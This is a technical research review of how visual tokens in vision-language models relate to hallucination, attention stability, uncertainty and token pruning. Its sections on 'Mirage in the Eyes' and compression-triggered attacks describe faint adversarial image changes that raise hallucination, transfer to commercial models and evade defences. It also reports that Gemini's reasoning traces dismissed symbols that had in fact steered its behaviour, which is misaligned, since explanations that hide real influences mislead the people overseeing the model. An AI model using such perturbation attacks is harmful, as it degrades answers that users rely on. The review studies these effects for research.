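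SAFE also shows why description length matters. It reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 56.2 with beam search to 53.0, but the average description also shrank from 102.6 to 95.3 words. Dividing the score by the length gives 0.55 before and 0.56 after, so the improvement disappears. Zhao and colleagues' own length-corrected figures, 0.62 and 0.60, still show a small improvement. EAZY's reduction in CHAIR-S is more than three times as large as SAFE's, so slightly shorter descriptions probably couldn't explain all of it.

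### How many hallucinations are visual?

Che and colleagues estimate that visual bias is the main cause of 80 percent of hallucinations. They added heavy noise to the Hall-COCO images, so that little of the original picture was recognisable, and found that about 20 percent of the hallucinated objects still appeared in the descriptions. EAZY failed to remove 43 percent of these. The researchers attribute those objects, 8.6 percent of all the hallucinations, to the language model's prior expectations, and the remaining 11.4 percent to other causes.

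The 80 percent estimate is almost certainly too high. A model might mention a nonexistent microwave because it correctly recognises a kitchen. Heavy noise hides the kitchen, so the model stops mentioning the microwave, and this method counts the hallucination as a visual mistake. The method shows that the hallucination depended on the image, but not whether the model misread a patch or read the scene correctly and then wrongly expected a microwave. Masking a few patches is a better test because most of the kitchen stays visible, and it gave the lower estimate of about two thirds.

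### Models with a fixed visual vocabulary

In LLaVA, every visual token is a new vector, so no two images share exactly the same tokens. Some other models use a discrete image tokenizer, which replaces each part of the image with the closest entry from a fixed list, such as Chameleon's list of 8,192 entries. The same visual token then appears in many images, much as a word appears in many sentences, so researchers can count which tokens tend to occur together.

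In *Image Tokens Matter*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used these counts to look for a visual version of the contextual prior. They converted the images of a COCO validation set into tokens and connected pairs of tokens that often appeared close together or on the same object. A neural network turned these connections into a vector for each token, and a clustering algorithm grouped tokens with similar vectors. An image of a kitchen, for example, might contain many tokens from one cluster but lack others from that cluster that are common in other kitchens.

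They then had Janus-Pro-7B describe 1,000 AMBER images and compared three groups of tokens for each image:

- tokens from the image's most common cluster that appear in the image
- tokens from the same cluster that do not appear in the image
- tokens in the image that belong to other clusters

For each group, they listed the objects that its tokens most often represent and checked how many of the hallucinated objects were on the list. The list for the absent tokens included the largest share, by 5 to 10 percentage points. The link between tokens and hallucinated objects was much weaker for clusters that were less common in the image.

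If absent tokens contribute to hallucination, EAZY can't remove that source, because it can only zero tokens that are in the input. But this comparison favours absent tokens. Tokens in the image will mostly represent objects in the image, so they will rarely match hallucinated objects, which by definition aren't there. A better test would be whether absent tokens predict hallucinated objects better than they predict other plausible objects that the model left out. Janus-Pro also combines its discrete tokenizer with a continuous encoder, so it may not rely on the discrete tokens alone.

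The intervention gives better evidence. During generation, the researchers subtract the influence of each absent token from the internal vectors of the visual tokens that are present:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i - \gamma\, (\hat h_i \cdot \hat h_a)\, h_a$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the state of a visual token in the image, *h<sub>a</sub>* is the state of the absent token, the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1, and *γ* sets the strength of the edit. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the more the edit removes.

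The table shows CHAIR-S on Object HalBench, another benchmark for hallucination in free descriptions. The middle column shows the results of applying the same edit to tokens from simpler clusters, which group tokens by how similar their vectors are rather than how often they occur together.

| Model | No edit | Edit with simple clusters | Edit with co-occurrence clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 46.2 | 43.7 | 38.6 |
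| Janus-Pro-7B | 19.3 | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Emu3-13B | 23.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

The middle column is a control that the tests on LLaVA lack. Editing with the wrong tokens helped only a little, so most of the improvement seems to depend on which tokens the method chooses. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers tuned the strength and layer of the edit for their own clusters and used the same settings for the simple ones. On AMBER, coverage of real objects rose slightly in all three models, which suggests that the models weren't just naming fewer objects.

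*Image Tokens Matter* studies different models than EAZY does, and its method doesn't work on LLaVA without changes. But it shows that a contextual prior can come from images as well as text, because a model can learn from images that certain visual patterns belong together.

### Descriptions without an image

Visual tokens can't explain every invented detail, because models also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them, without the images, to commercial models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing more than 60 percent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind benchmarks often use, the rate was 90 to 100 percent for most models.

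The researchers call this the mirage effect. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds false details to a real image, because here the model answers as if it had an image when it was given none. It often invents specific details, such as a licence plate number. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total. The model was apparently filling in what people usually ask about, and people often ask about a medical scan because something is wrong.

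Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. Lucky guesses inflate this figure. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of four-option questions correctly with the images and 52 percent without them. It keeps 74 percent of its accuracy, but only 60 percent of its advantage over random guessing, which would get 25 percent right. Even so, much of what these benchmarks measure clearly doesn't require an image.

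Guessing is only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, GPT-5.1 did worse in nearly all benchmark categories when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, even though it had the same questions and the same knowledge. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model draws on more of its associations when it assumes an image is present. Telling it to guess might also make it more cautious or more likely to decline to answer.

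To get a cleaner measure, researchers removed every question that at least one of three models could answer without an image. The Decoder reports that this eliminated 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks. But the filter also removes many questions by chance. Three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer 58 percent of the time.

The mirage effect shows that text alone can lead a model to make detailed visual claims. This makes the contextual prior a more plausible cause of hallucinations about real images, but it doesn't show how often the prior causes them. The models tested are also much larger than LLaVA-1.5, so the results may not carry over to it.

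Zhao and colleagues offer a more direct way to measure the image's role, by comparing each word's probability with the real image and with all the visual information set to zero:

$$\Delta_t(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image}) - \log P(w \mid \text{zeros})$$

A value near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the word without the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second, so later words depend much less on the image. This fits Fazli and colleagues' finding that hallucinated words tend to come late.

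On 100 COCO images, however, hallucinated words averaged 0.185 and all other words 0.211. The difference is very small, since the image made hallucinated words about 20 percent more likely and other words about 23 percent more likely. The other words include ones such as "the" and "with", which depend little on any image, so real objects alone would probably score higher. Comparing only real and hallucinated objects, at similar positions in the description, would better measure how much hallucinated words depend on the image.

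## How small changes to an image affect tokens and answers

If a model's answers depend on a few visual tokens, a small change to the image could change the answers by disturbing those tokens. To test this, researchers need to measure whether the change shifts attention, whether it alters the answer, and whether a few tokens are responsible. Most studies measure only one or two of these. Slight changes to a photograph shift attention noticeably but usually don't affect whether the answer is correct. Changes designed to mislead the model harm its answers more, but it is much less clear that a few tokens are responsible.

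### Attention shifts more than answers do

Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly altered images. They shrank each image to three quarters of its size and enlarged it again, tinted it blue, blurred it, or added mild random noise. In some tests they also changed the brightness or colour saturation, or mirrored the image.

Attention was measured inside the vision encoder, before the question could affect it. In a sports photograph, tokens on the players and the ball kept receiving attention, while tokens in less informative areas received fluctuating amounts, sometimes briefly a lot. Of the 64 most-attended tokens in the original images, about 70 percent were still in the top 64 after the small changes to the images. A random selection of 64 tokens would have included 11 percent of them, so the ranking was unstable but far from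 arbitrary.

The answers were steadier. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the model scored 61.9 percent on the original images and 62.0 to 62.3 percent on the altered ones. Each type of change switched 4.3 to 5.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This count leaves out wrong answers that became different wrong answers. Long descriptions may also be less stable than GQA's short answers.

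The researchers scored each token's instability by dividing the standard deviation of its attention across the altered images by its average attention:

$$u_i = \frac{\sigma(a_i^1,\ldots,a_i^K)}{\mu(a_i^1,\ldots,a_i^K)+\epsilon}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the attention on token *i* in altered image *k*, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one token receives attention of 0.010, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010, and another receives 0.002, 0.018, 0.004 and 0.016. Both average 0.010, but their instability scores are 0.07 and 0.71.

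Removing unstable tokens reduced GQA accuracy less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers matched the two groups for average attention. The match was approximate, and in one comparison the unstable tokens received about a fifth more attention, which makes their smaller effect on accuracy more surprising.

The published instability scores don't fit the large shifts the researchers describe. The group averages range from 0.0005 to 0.0028, which under the formula would mean that attention typically varied by less than 0.3 percent. The researchers may have reported the standard deviations without dividing them by the average. If so, the variation in the least stable group would be about as large as its average attention.

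Attention still helped identify the tokens that influenced answers. Removing the 128 most-attended tokens lowered accuracy to 58.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for removing 128 random tokens. Removing the same tokens from altered images gave accuracies of 59.3 and 61.4 percent. So the tokens that mattered in the original image still mattered after the change, even though their attention weights had changed.

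### Different tokens, similar scores

Song, Ham and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which tokens to keep. One selects the tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder, and the other selects tokens that differ from one another and relate to the question. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with each selection and the overlap between the two sets (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one).

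| Benchmark | Tokens kept | Attention-based score | Diversity-based score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 128 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.39 |
| VQAv2 | 128 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 0.34 |
| MMBench | 128 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 0.39 |
| GQA | 128 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 0.30 |
| TextVQA | 64 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 64 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 |
| MMBench | 64 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.22 |
| GQA | 64 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.18 |

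An overlap of 0.18 means that the two sets of 64 tokens share about 20, while two random sets would share about seven. The selectors agree more than expected by chance, but most of their choices differ.

Sets with low overlap can still contain similar information. If one selector keeps the left half of a cow and the other keeps the right half, their overlap on the cow is zero, but both sets show a cow. In the reported examples, overlap was 0.24 to 0.31 for questions about prominent objects such as a surfer or an aeroplane, and 0.07 to 0.15 for questions about the background. The attention-based selector tended to keep tokens from the prominent objects even when the question was about something on the wall.

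Selectors with similar average scores also differ on individual questions. With 64 tokens on GQA, the model answered 8.1 percent of the questions correctly only with the diversity-based selector and 5.3 percent correctly only with the attention-based one. The choice of selector therefore affected about one question in seven. Random variation within one selector had a much smaller effect, as two versions of the attention-based selector that used different image changes disagreed on only 2.4 percent.

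### What CoRePruner gains from stable tokens

CoRePruner, the method Song, Ham and colleagues built on these findings, combines the two selectors. It first chooses a varied set of tokens by maximising the determinant of a matrix of their similarities, weighted by relevance to the question. For two equally relevant tokens with similarity *s*, the determinant is proportional to

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-s^2$$

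A pair of near-duplicate tokens with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, while a pair of very different tokens with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99. CoRePruner then fills the remaining places with the tokens with the highest *a<sub>i</sub>*/(1 + *u<sub>i</sub>*), which lowers the attention scores of unstable tokens. The tokens added in this step make up 30 percent of the final set on benchmarks with short answers and 50 percent on the others.

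With 128, 64 and 32 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 99.3, 97.6 and 95.0 percent of its full performance across nine benchmarks. The best competing method at each token count kept 98.6, 96.0 and 93.9 percent. The advantage was larger in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which kept 95.2 percent with about a tenth of its tokens, compared with 90.3 percent for the best competing method.

Most of this gain seems to come from combining the selectors. With 64 tokens, adding the stability score raised GQA accuracy from 58.6 to 59.0 percent and TextVQA from 56.1 to 56.4. The gain on MM-Vet was one point, but that benchmark has only 218 questions. On POPE with 32 tokens, CoRePruner scored 88.0 and CDPruner, which doesn't use stability, scored 87.9. This is little evidence that choosing stable tokens reduces hallucination.

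CoRePruner also has to encode four altered copies of every image. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it took 233 milliseconds per input, compared with 323 for the full model and about 110 for two other pruning methods. Those two methods could keep more tokens and still take no longer than CoRePruner, so comparing them at equal token counts favours CoRePruner.

### Tokens with uncertain encodings

A token's content can also be unstable. Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, argue that some hallucinations begin with tokens that the vision encoder represents unreliably. They focus on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what a model has learned, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, as when a photograph is too dark to show an object clearly.

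Monte Carlo dropout, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. Seo and colleagues ran the encoder 1,000 times per image and grouped the most uncertain tokens by their variance. Groups with higher variance had worse CHAIR scores, with *p* < 0.05 in a rank correlation test. A low *p*-value shows only that the relationship is unlikely to be chance, so it doesn't support the slides' description of the relationship as strong. Because the scores are averaged within groups, they also don't show how well uncertainty predicts hallucination in a single image.

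Because 1,000 runs are slow, the researchers replaced them with a search for a tiny change to the image that moves its encoding as far as possible. The search takes 100 steps. They then measure how far each token has moved:

$$U_i^{(l)} = \lVert f_i^{(l)}(x+\delta) - f_i^{(l)}(x)\rVert$$

Here *x* is the image, *δ* is the tiny change, and *f<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(l)</sup> is the vector for token *i* after encoder layer *l*. Seo and colleagues combine the results from several early layers and mark the tokens whose vectors move most as uncertain. They report that the resulting maps look similar to those from dropout and take about a fifth of the time. They also prove that the movement gives an upper bound on a token's uncertainty if the change in the encoder's internal vectors is small, a condition that holds better in the early layers.

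To reduce hallucination, they mask the uncertain tokens during attention in the encoder's middle layers, so that other patches draw less information from them. They tested this on three models with five ways of generating text. Both the measured uncertainty and the CHAIR scores fell, again with *p* < 0.05. This is better evidence than the correlation, but showing that the tokens' uncertainty matters would require comparing these results with those from masking an equal number of stable tokens.

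Seo and colleagues' method also differs from zeroing hallucinatory image tokens, which targets the evidence for one particular word. They choose tokens before the model writes anything, and masking those tokens can change the encoding of the whole image.

*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty by projecting visual tokens onto text instead of changing the image. It then masks selected uncertain tokens while the model generates its answer. *SHIELD* (2025) uses small image changes to find objects that the model is likely to hallucinate when its encoder is disturbed, then makes the model less likely to mention them.

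*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) measured uncertainty about the next word in four image-captioning models. Epistemic uncertainty predicted hallucination better than aleatoric uncertainty did, but both correlations were weak.

### Harmless blur and misleading backgrounds

A model's uncertainty doesn't always show whether it is hallucinating. In *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared blurred images with images whose backgrounds they had mixed with other content. They first used semantic entropy, a measure that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups. Blur raised the entropy quickly, but the misleading backgrounds had much less effect. If a background leads a model to make the same mistake every time,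 the model's answers are consistent and the entropy stays low.

Their alternative, Semantic Divergence, checks whether the answers change when most of the background is gone. An object detector finds the objects mentioned in the question, and the method crops the image around them. It then compares the answers to the crop with the answers to the full image:

$$\text{SD} = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{crop}) \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{crop})}{P(s \mid \text{full image})}$$

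Here *s* is a group of answers with the same meaning. Suppose the question is whether a cup is red or blue, and the cup is actually blue. With invented probabilities, the two measures could give:

| Image | Answers to full image | Answers to crop | Semantic entropy | Semantic Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% red, 50% blue | 50% red, 50% blue | 0.69 | 0 |
| Red background | 90% red, 10% blue | 20% red, 80% blue | 0.33 | 1.36 |

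Semantic entropy is higher for the blurred image, even though the model's uncertainty about that image is reasonable, but Semantic Divergence is higher for the image that misleads the model. In the researchers' tests, Semantic Divergence stayed nearly constant under blur and rose sharply with the misleading backgrounds.

The improvement in detecting wrong answers was smaller. On AdVQA, a set of difficult visual questions, the method reached an AUC of 76.8 percent. Semantic entropy reached 75.5 percent in InternVL2-8B and 73.6 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A faster version that compares word vectors instead of grouping answers cut computation by nearly half and performed similarly.

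If a model resizes every image to the same dimensions, cropping makes the object take up more patches. The answer could then improve because the object is encoded in more detail, and not only because misleading context is gone. It is also unclear what to crop when the question is about an object that isn't in the image.

The result fits the contextual prior, since the background can influence an answer about something in the foreground. But the background may cover hundreds of tokens, and the crop changes nearly all of them, so the test can't show whether a few of them caused the result.

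Blur and noise are harmless only when mild. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) found that adding more noise to whole images made models rely more on their prior expectations and hallucinate more. Song, Ham and colleagues kept their changes mild enough to preserve the meaning of the image.

### An attack that exploits attention sinks

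Random noise is a weak test of what an attacker could do. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed faint image changes that make attention sinks more likely to form while the model writes its response. They had noticed that descriptions tend to become less relevant to the image after such a sink appears. These sinks are mostly punctuation and minor words in the response, not visual tokens.

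They attacked four open models and had GPT-4 use human annotations of each image to judge which sentences contained hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated sentences. The ranges cover three attack strengths, which allowed each pixel value to change by up to 2, 5 or 8 out of 255.

| Model | Original image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 60.3–63.3 | 64.9–68.4 |
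| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 57.4–59.1 | 60.3–65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 58.7–63.4 | 61.0–64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 51.8–56.1 | 56.0–57.9 |

The attack increased hallucination at every strength in all four models, but the effect was modest. In MiniGPT-4, the weakest random noise increased hallucination almost as much as the strongest attack. In LLaVA-1.5, the number of hallucinated words per description fell, but their share rose at two of the three strengths because the descriptions became shorter.

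Images altered to attack one model also affected others. Those altered using LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's share of hallucinated sentences by 10.9 percentage points, more than images altered using Shikra itself. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points in GPT-4o mini and 5.3 points in Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access.

They then tested five defences. OPERA discourages sink patterns during generation, and VCD compares the model's predictions with those for a distorted image. "Less is More" retrains the model to stop before it adds unsupported details, and LRV-Instruction retrains it with examples of incorrect instructions. LURE uses a second model to revise the description. The table gives the highest percentage of hallucinated sentences across the three attack strengths.

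| Model and defence | Original image | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.3 | 55.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Less is More" | 43.7 | 52.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.7 | 60.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The attack increased hallucination with every defence, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it broke them all. However, five of the six results under attack are still better than the worst result for the same model with no defence (65.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 64.6 for MiniGPT-4). The researchers also tried stopping the response before a sink appeared, which reduced hallucination but shortened the descriptions by 45 percent and lowered their quality scores by 64 percent.

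The attack shows that faint changes to an image can make answers worse, but it does not show that the sinks alone are responsible. The changes alter the encoding of the whole image, which could increase hallucination for other reasons. Blocking attention to the new sinks while keeping the altered image would test their role more directly. Because these sinks are text tokens in the response, the result would not contradict the finding that removing visual sinks often makes little difference.

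### Symbols that steer unrelated tasks

An image can also influence the answer to an unrelated question. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked models to write a short program that visits every item in a branching data structure. A valid program can use either recursion, where a function calls itself, or iteration, where a loop repeats steps. The researchers added a picture of a simple coloured shape, told the model to look at it, and collected 20 solutions for each shape.

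Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without an image and always used it with a red heart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it 40 percent of the time without an image and 90 percent with a yellow tick. The researchers tried 288 symbols, so the best result will be partly luck, but chance alone would probably raise Gemini's best score by only about 30 points. The effect also held across colours in Claude Opus 4.7, where hearts raised the use of recursion by an average of 79 points and triangles by 83.

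Several controls suggest that the content of the image was responsible:

- Random noise and ordinary photographs did not increase the use of recursion, so adding visual tokens was not enough.
- Text descriptions such as "an image of a yellow heart" had effects that correlated only weakly with those of the images, even when the researchers repeated the text to match the image's token count.
- Shuffling the pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the shape, greatly weakened the effect. Rotating the shape did too.

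A heart's outline usually spans several patches, which the model has to combine to recognise the heart. The information could then end up in one token or in many. The researchers could not inspect or remove individual tokens because the models are closed, and they leave the mechanism open. They suggest, as one possibility, that the model represents some symbols in a similar way to concepts such as recursion.

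The models' explanations did not reliably reflect this influence. When a symbol changed Gemini's behaviour, Gemini dismissed it as irrelevant in 71.5 percent of its reasoning traces. Some symbols also had strong effects when the prompt didn't mention the image, though often not the same symbols as when it did.

### Whether a few tokens cause the instability

The clearest evidence that a few tokens can cause failures comes from models that discard most of their visual tokens to save computation. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) reports that models are generally robust to small random image changes when they use every visual token, but become highly vulnerable when they compress the image into fewer tokens, and that this vulnerability increases as they keep fewer.

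An attacker can also target compression, because a small change to the image can affect which tokens the model keeps. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that preserve the full model's behaviour but cause errors after compression. Checking the full model would miss these errors. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) also describes pruning methods that work as defences, including one that removes visually misaligned tokens.

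In these cases the answer depends on a few tokens because the model has no others left. A model with all its tokens can often use neighbouring patches that contain similar evidence, which may be why mild blur and noise change so few answers.

For full models, the most relevant evidence comes from local changes to the image. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed some hallucinations by masking patches. This shows that a small region can matter, but painting over a patch removes all of its content, which is a much larger change than adding faint noise.

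A better test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could find a slight image change that alters an answer, then run the model on the original image, swapping in the altered image's versions of only the ten tokens that changed most. If the answer still changed, and swapping ten other tokens had no effect, the first ten would be enough to cause the instability. If the answer changed only after hundreds of swaps, the instability would depend on the image as a whole.

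## What pruning trials show about which tokens are needed

Token pruning deletes some of an image's visual tokens, mainly so that the language model has fewer to process and runs faster. It can also test which tokens are needed. If a model still answers correctly with 64 of an image's 576 visual tokens, those 64 tokens and the question were enough for that answer.

Removing most of a model's visual tokens lowers its scores only moderately on many benchmarks, but sharply reduces its ability to read text in images. The effect on hallucination is mixed. Some pruned models hallucinate fewer objects, but largely because they mention fewer objects overall.

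### How pruning works

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Give every visual token a score.
2. Choose a budget, which is the number of tokens to keep.
3. Keep the best-scoring tokens and delete the rest, either before the language model starts or after one of its layers.

FastV, a 2024 method that many later papers use for comparison, prunes visual tokens inside the language model. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the first two layers process every token. FastV then ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last prompt token in the second layer, and deletes the low-ranked ones from all later layers. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different score, the average attention a visual token receives from all the tokens after it, including other visual tokens.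 FastV results in different papers may therefore come from different methods.

Deleting a token is also different from setting it to zero, because a zeroed token still receives some attention, and several hundred of them can take a large share. Tan and colleagues compared the two in LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 tokens. Accuracy on POPE was 77.8 percent when FastV deleted the other tokens and 50.1 percent, about the same as guessing, when it zeroed them. EAZY also zeroes tokens, but only about nine of 576, so this effect should be much smaller.

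Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, approximate the language model's computation as

$$\text{operations} \approx T\,(4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm)$$

where *T* is the number of layers, *n* the number of tokens, *d* the length of each token's vector and *m* the width of the feed-forward networks. Papers on pruning often stress the term with *n*², but for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 576 visual tokens and 60 others, it makes up only about 3 percent of the total. The cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. In Tan and colleagues' measurements, cutting the visual tokens to 64 made the input 5.1 times shorter, and the language model processed large batches 5.0 times as fast. For a single question, FastV saved only about 7 of 53 milliseconds, partly because the vision encoder still had to process the whole image.

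### Attention, diversity and relevance

Attention-based methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. FastV uses attention inside the language model. Others, such as VisionZip and FasterVLM, keep the patches that receive the most attention from the vision encoder's class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image.

Diversity-based methods avoid keeping several tokens with similar content. DART picks a few reference tokens and drops those that closely resemble them. DivPrune looks for a set *S* in which even the two most similar tokens are as different as possible, while coverage selection tries to give every original token a similar one in the set:

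$$\text{DivPrune: } \max_S \min_{a,b \in S} d(a,b), \qquad \text{coverage: } \max_S \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \max_{s \in S} \cos(f_u, f_s)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two tokens, *N* is the number of original tokens and *f* is a token's vector from the encoder.

A third group of methods scores tokens by their relevance to the question. CDPruner combines relevance with diversity. Suppose an image has four patches and only two can be kept. Two patches of sky receive 50 and 30 percent of the attention, a bus 15 percent and a street sign 5 percent. An attention-based method keeps both patches of sky, while a diversity-based method keeps at most one. If the question is about the sign, a relevance-based method should keep the sign, even though it gets the least attention.

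### How many tokens a task needs

*S2Prune* (Jia, Tang and Yang, 2026) tests LLaVA-OneVision-7B with its 729 visual tokens cut to 160, 80 and 40. The table compares FastV, CDPruner and the paper's own method, also called S2Prune, which spreads the tokens it keeps over the image and keeps more of them in detailed areas.

| Tokens kept | Method | ScienceQA | MMBench | MMMU | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
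| 729 | No pruning | 91.3 | 85.4 | 45.3 | 49.7 |
| 160 | FastV | 80.7 | 79.7 | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| 160 | CDPruner | 83.6 | 80.1 | 42.8 | 34.7 |
| 160 | S2Prune | 87.5 | 82.8 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| 80 | FastV | 77.2 | 75.7 | 43.7 | 13.0 |
| 80 | CDPruner | 80.4 | 76.7 | 42.9 | 24.4 |
| 80 | S2Prune | 83.5 | 80.0 | 44.1 | 32.1 |
| 40 | FastV | 75.8 | 68.6 | 42.0 | 8.0 |
| 40 | CDPruner | 78.5 | 70.3 | 41.3 | 16.9 |
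| 40 | S2Prune | 78.9 | 71.5 | 42.6 | 22.1 |

With 40 visual tokens, FastV keeps 83 percent of the original score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but only 16 percent on OCRBench, which tests reading. This makes sense because neighbouring image patches showing a dog carry much the same information, while neighbouring patches showing a line of text contain different letters.

The high scores on ScienceQA and MMMU, a set of university-level questions, are also partly due to the text of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.8 percent of ScienceQA's image questions correctly with the image and 58.9 percent without it. If LLaVA-OneVision is similar, its score after pruning is weak evidence of how many tokens it needs to understand a picture. OCRBench is a better test because a model can rarely guess the text on a sign.

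The best way to choose tokens may also depend on the image. Baek, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePruner*, measured how varied an image's tokens are with the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

Each *q<sub>i</sub>* is a singular value of the matrix of token vectors divided by the sum of all the singular values. It measures how much of the variation lies in one direction. Four equally important directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the variation and three others have 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

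Images with plain backgrounds, such as those for ScienceQA and three MME tasks on text and arithmetic, had average effective ranks between 49 and 78. With 64 tokens, attention-based selection did better on all four. POPE and three MME tasks about positions, scenes and counting had more complex images, with ranks between 102 and 109, and diversity-based selection did better on all of them. On POPE, diversity-based selection scored 86.0 and attention-based selection scored 77.4. The MME tasks are small, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any one of their scores.

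### What a correct answer after pruning shows

A correct answer after pruning shows that the remaining tokens were enough, but other sets of tokens might have worked equally well. Song, Ham and colleagues found that selectors with similar scores often keep mostly different tokens.

The result also does not show which tokens produced the original answer. The full model could have recognised a bus by its front, while the pruned model recognised it by a wheel or inferred it from the surrounding street.

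Pruning trials also need a random baseline, and random selection often does surprisingly well. When Tan and colleagues kept 64 random tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79.5 percent of POPE questions correctly, compared with 71.1 percent under FastV. Jia and colleagues found one likely reason. Across 1,000 MMBench examples on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FastV took nearly 58 percent of its tokens from the edge of the image, which makes up only about 31 percent of the area. It consistently chose tokens from some rows and columns of the grid more often than others, even though the images and questions varied, so a token's score can partly reflect its position. Keeping an evenly spaced grid of 64 tokens did better than random selection on four of five benchmarks.

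Another of their experiments tests how much the choice of individual tokens matters when the tokens are spread across the image. S2Prune divides the image into small cells and, in each cell, keeps the token that changes most in the language model's first layer. When the researchers kept a random token from each cell instead, the MMBench score fell only from 84.6 to 83.5 and ScienceQA from 81.0 to 79.6. TextVQA, which requires reading, fell from 55.2 to 44.9. For many questions, any reasonable spread of tokens works nearly as well, but reading text depends on which tokens are kept.

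### Removing sinks before selecting

Visual attention sinks are a problem for attention-based pruning because they take up places in the token budget. *SinkPruner* handles the sinks that arise in the vision encoder by averaging the 1 percent of tokens with the longest vectors (six tokens in LLaVA-1.5) into one token. Li, Hu and colleagues found that these tokens receive the most attention from the class token and are very similar to one another.

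SinkPruner then keeps some of the remaining tokens because they have high attention and others because they differ from those already chosen. Finally, in an early layer of the language model, it ranks these tokens by the average attention they receive from the text and drops the lowest.

When SinkPruner cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens to 64, the model kept an average of 96.5 percent of its full performance, compared with 94.7 percent for the best competing method. With 32 tokens, the figures were 91.2 and 87.2 percent. SinkPruner also had the best average when 89 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens were removed, but its POPE score of 78.3 was below FastV's 78.6 and HoloV's 80.7.

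The researchers also switched off one part of the method at a time:

| Version | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1754.1 | 61.6 |
| Sinks stay in the pool of tokens | 1705.6 | 59.9 |
| Sinks deleted without keeping their average | 1737.0 | 60.2 |
| No removal of near-duplicates | 1733.3 | 60.1 |
| No ranking by attention from the text | 1690.0 | 59.4 |

Dealing with the sinks helps, but no more than ranking tokens by attention from the text. Keeping the sinks' average works slightly better than deleting them, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that such tokens carry information about the whole scene.

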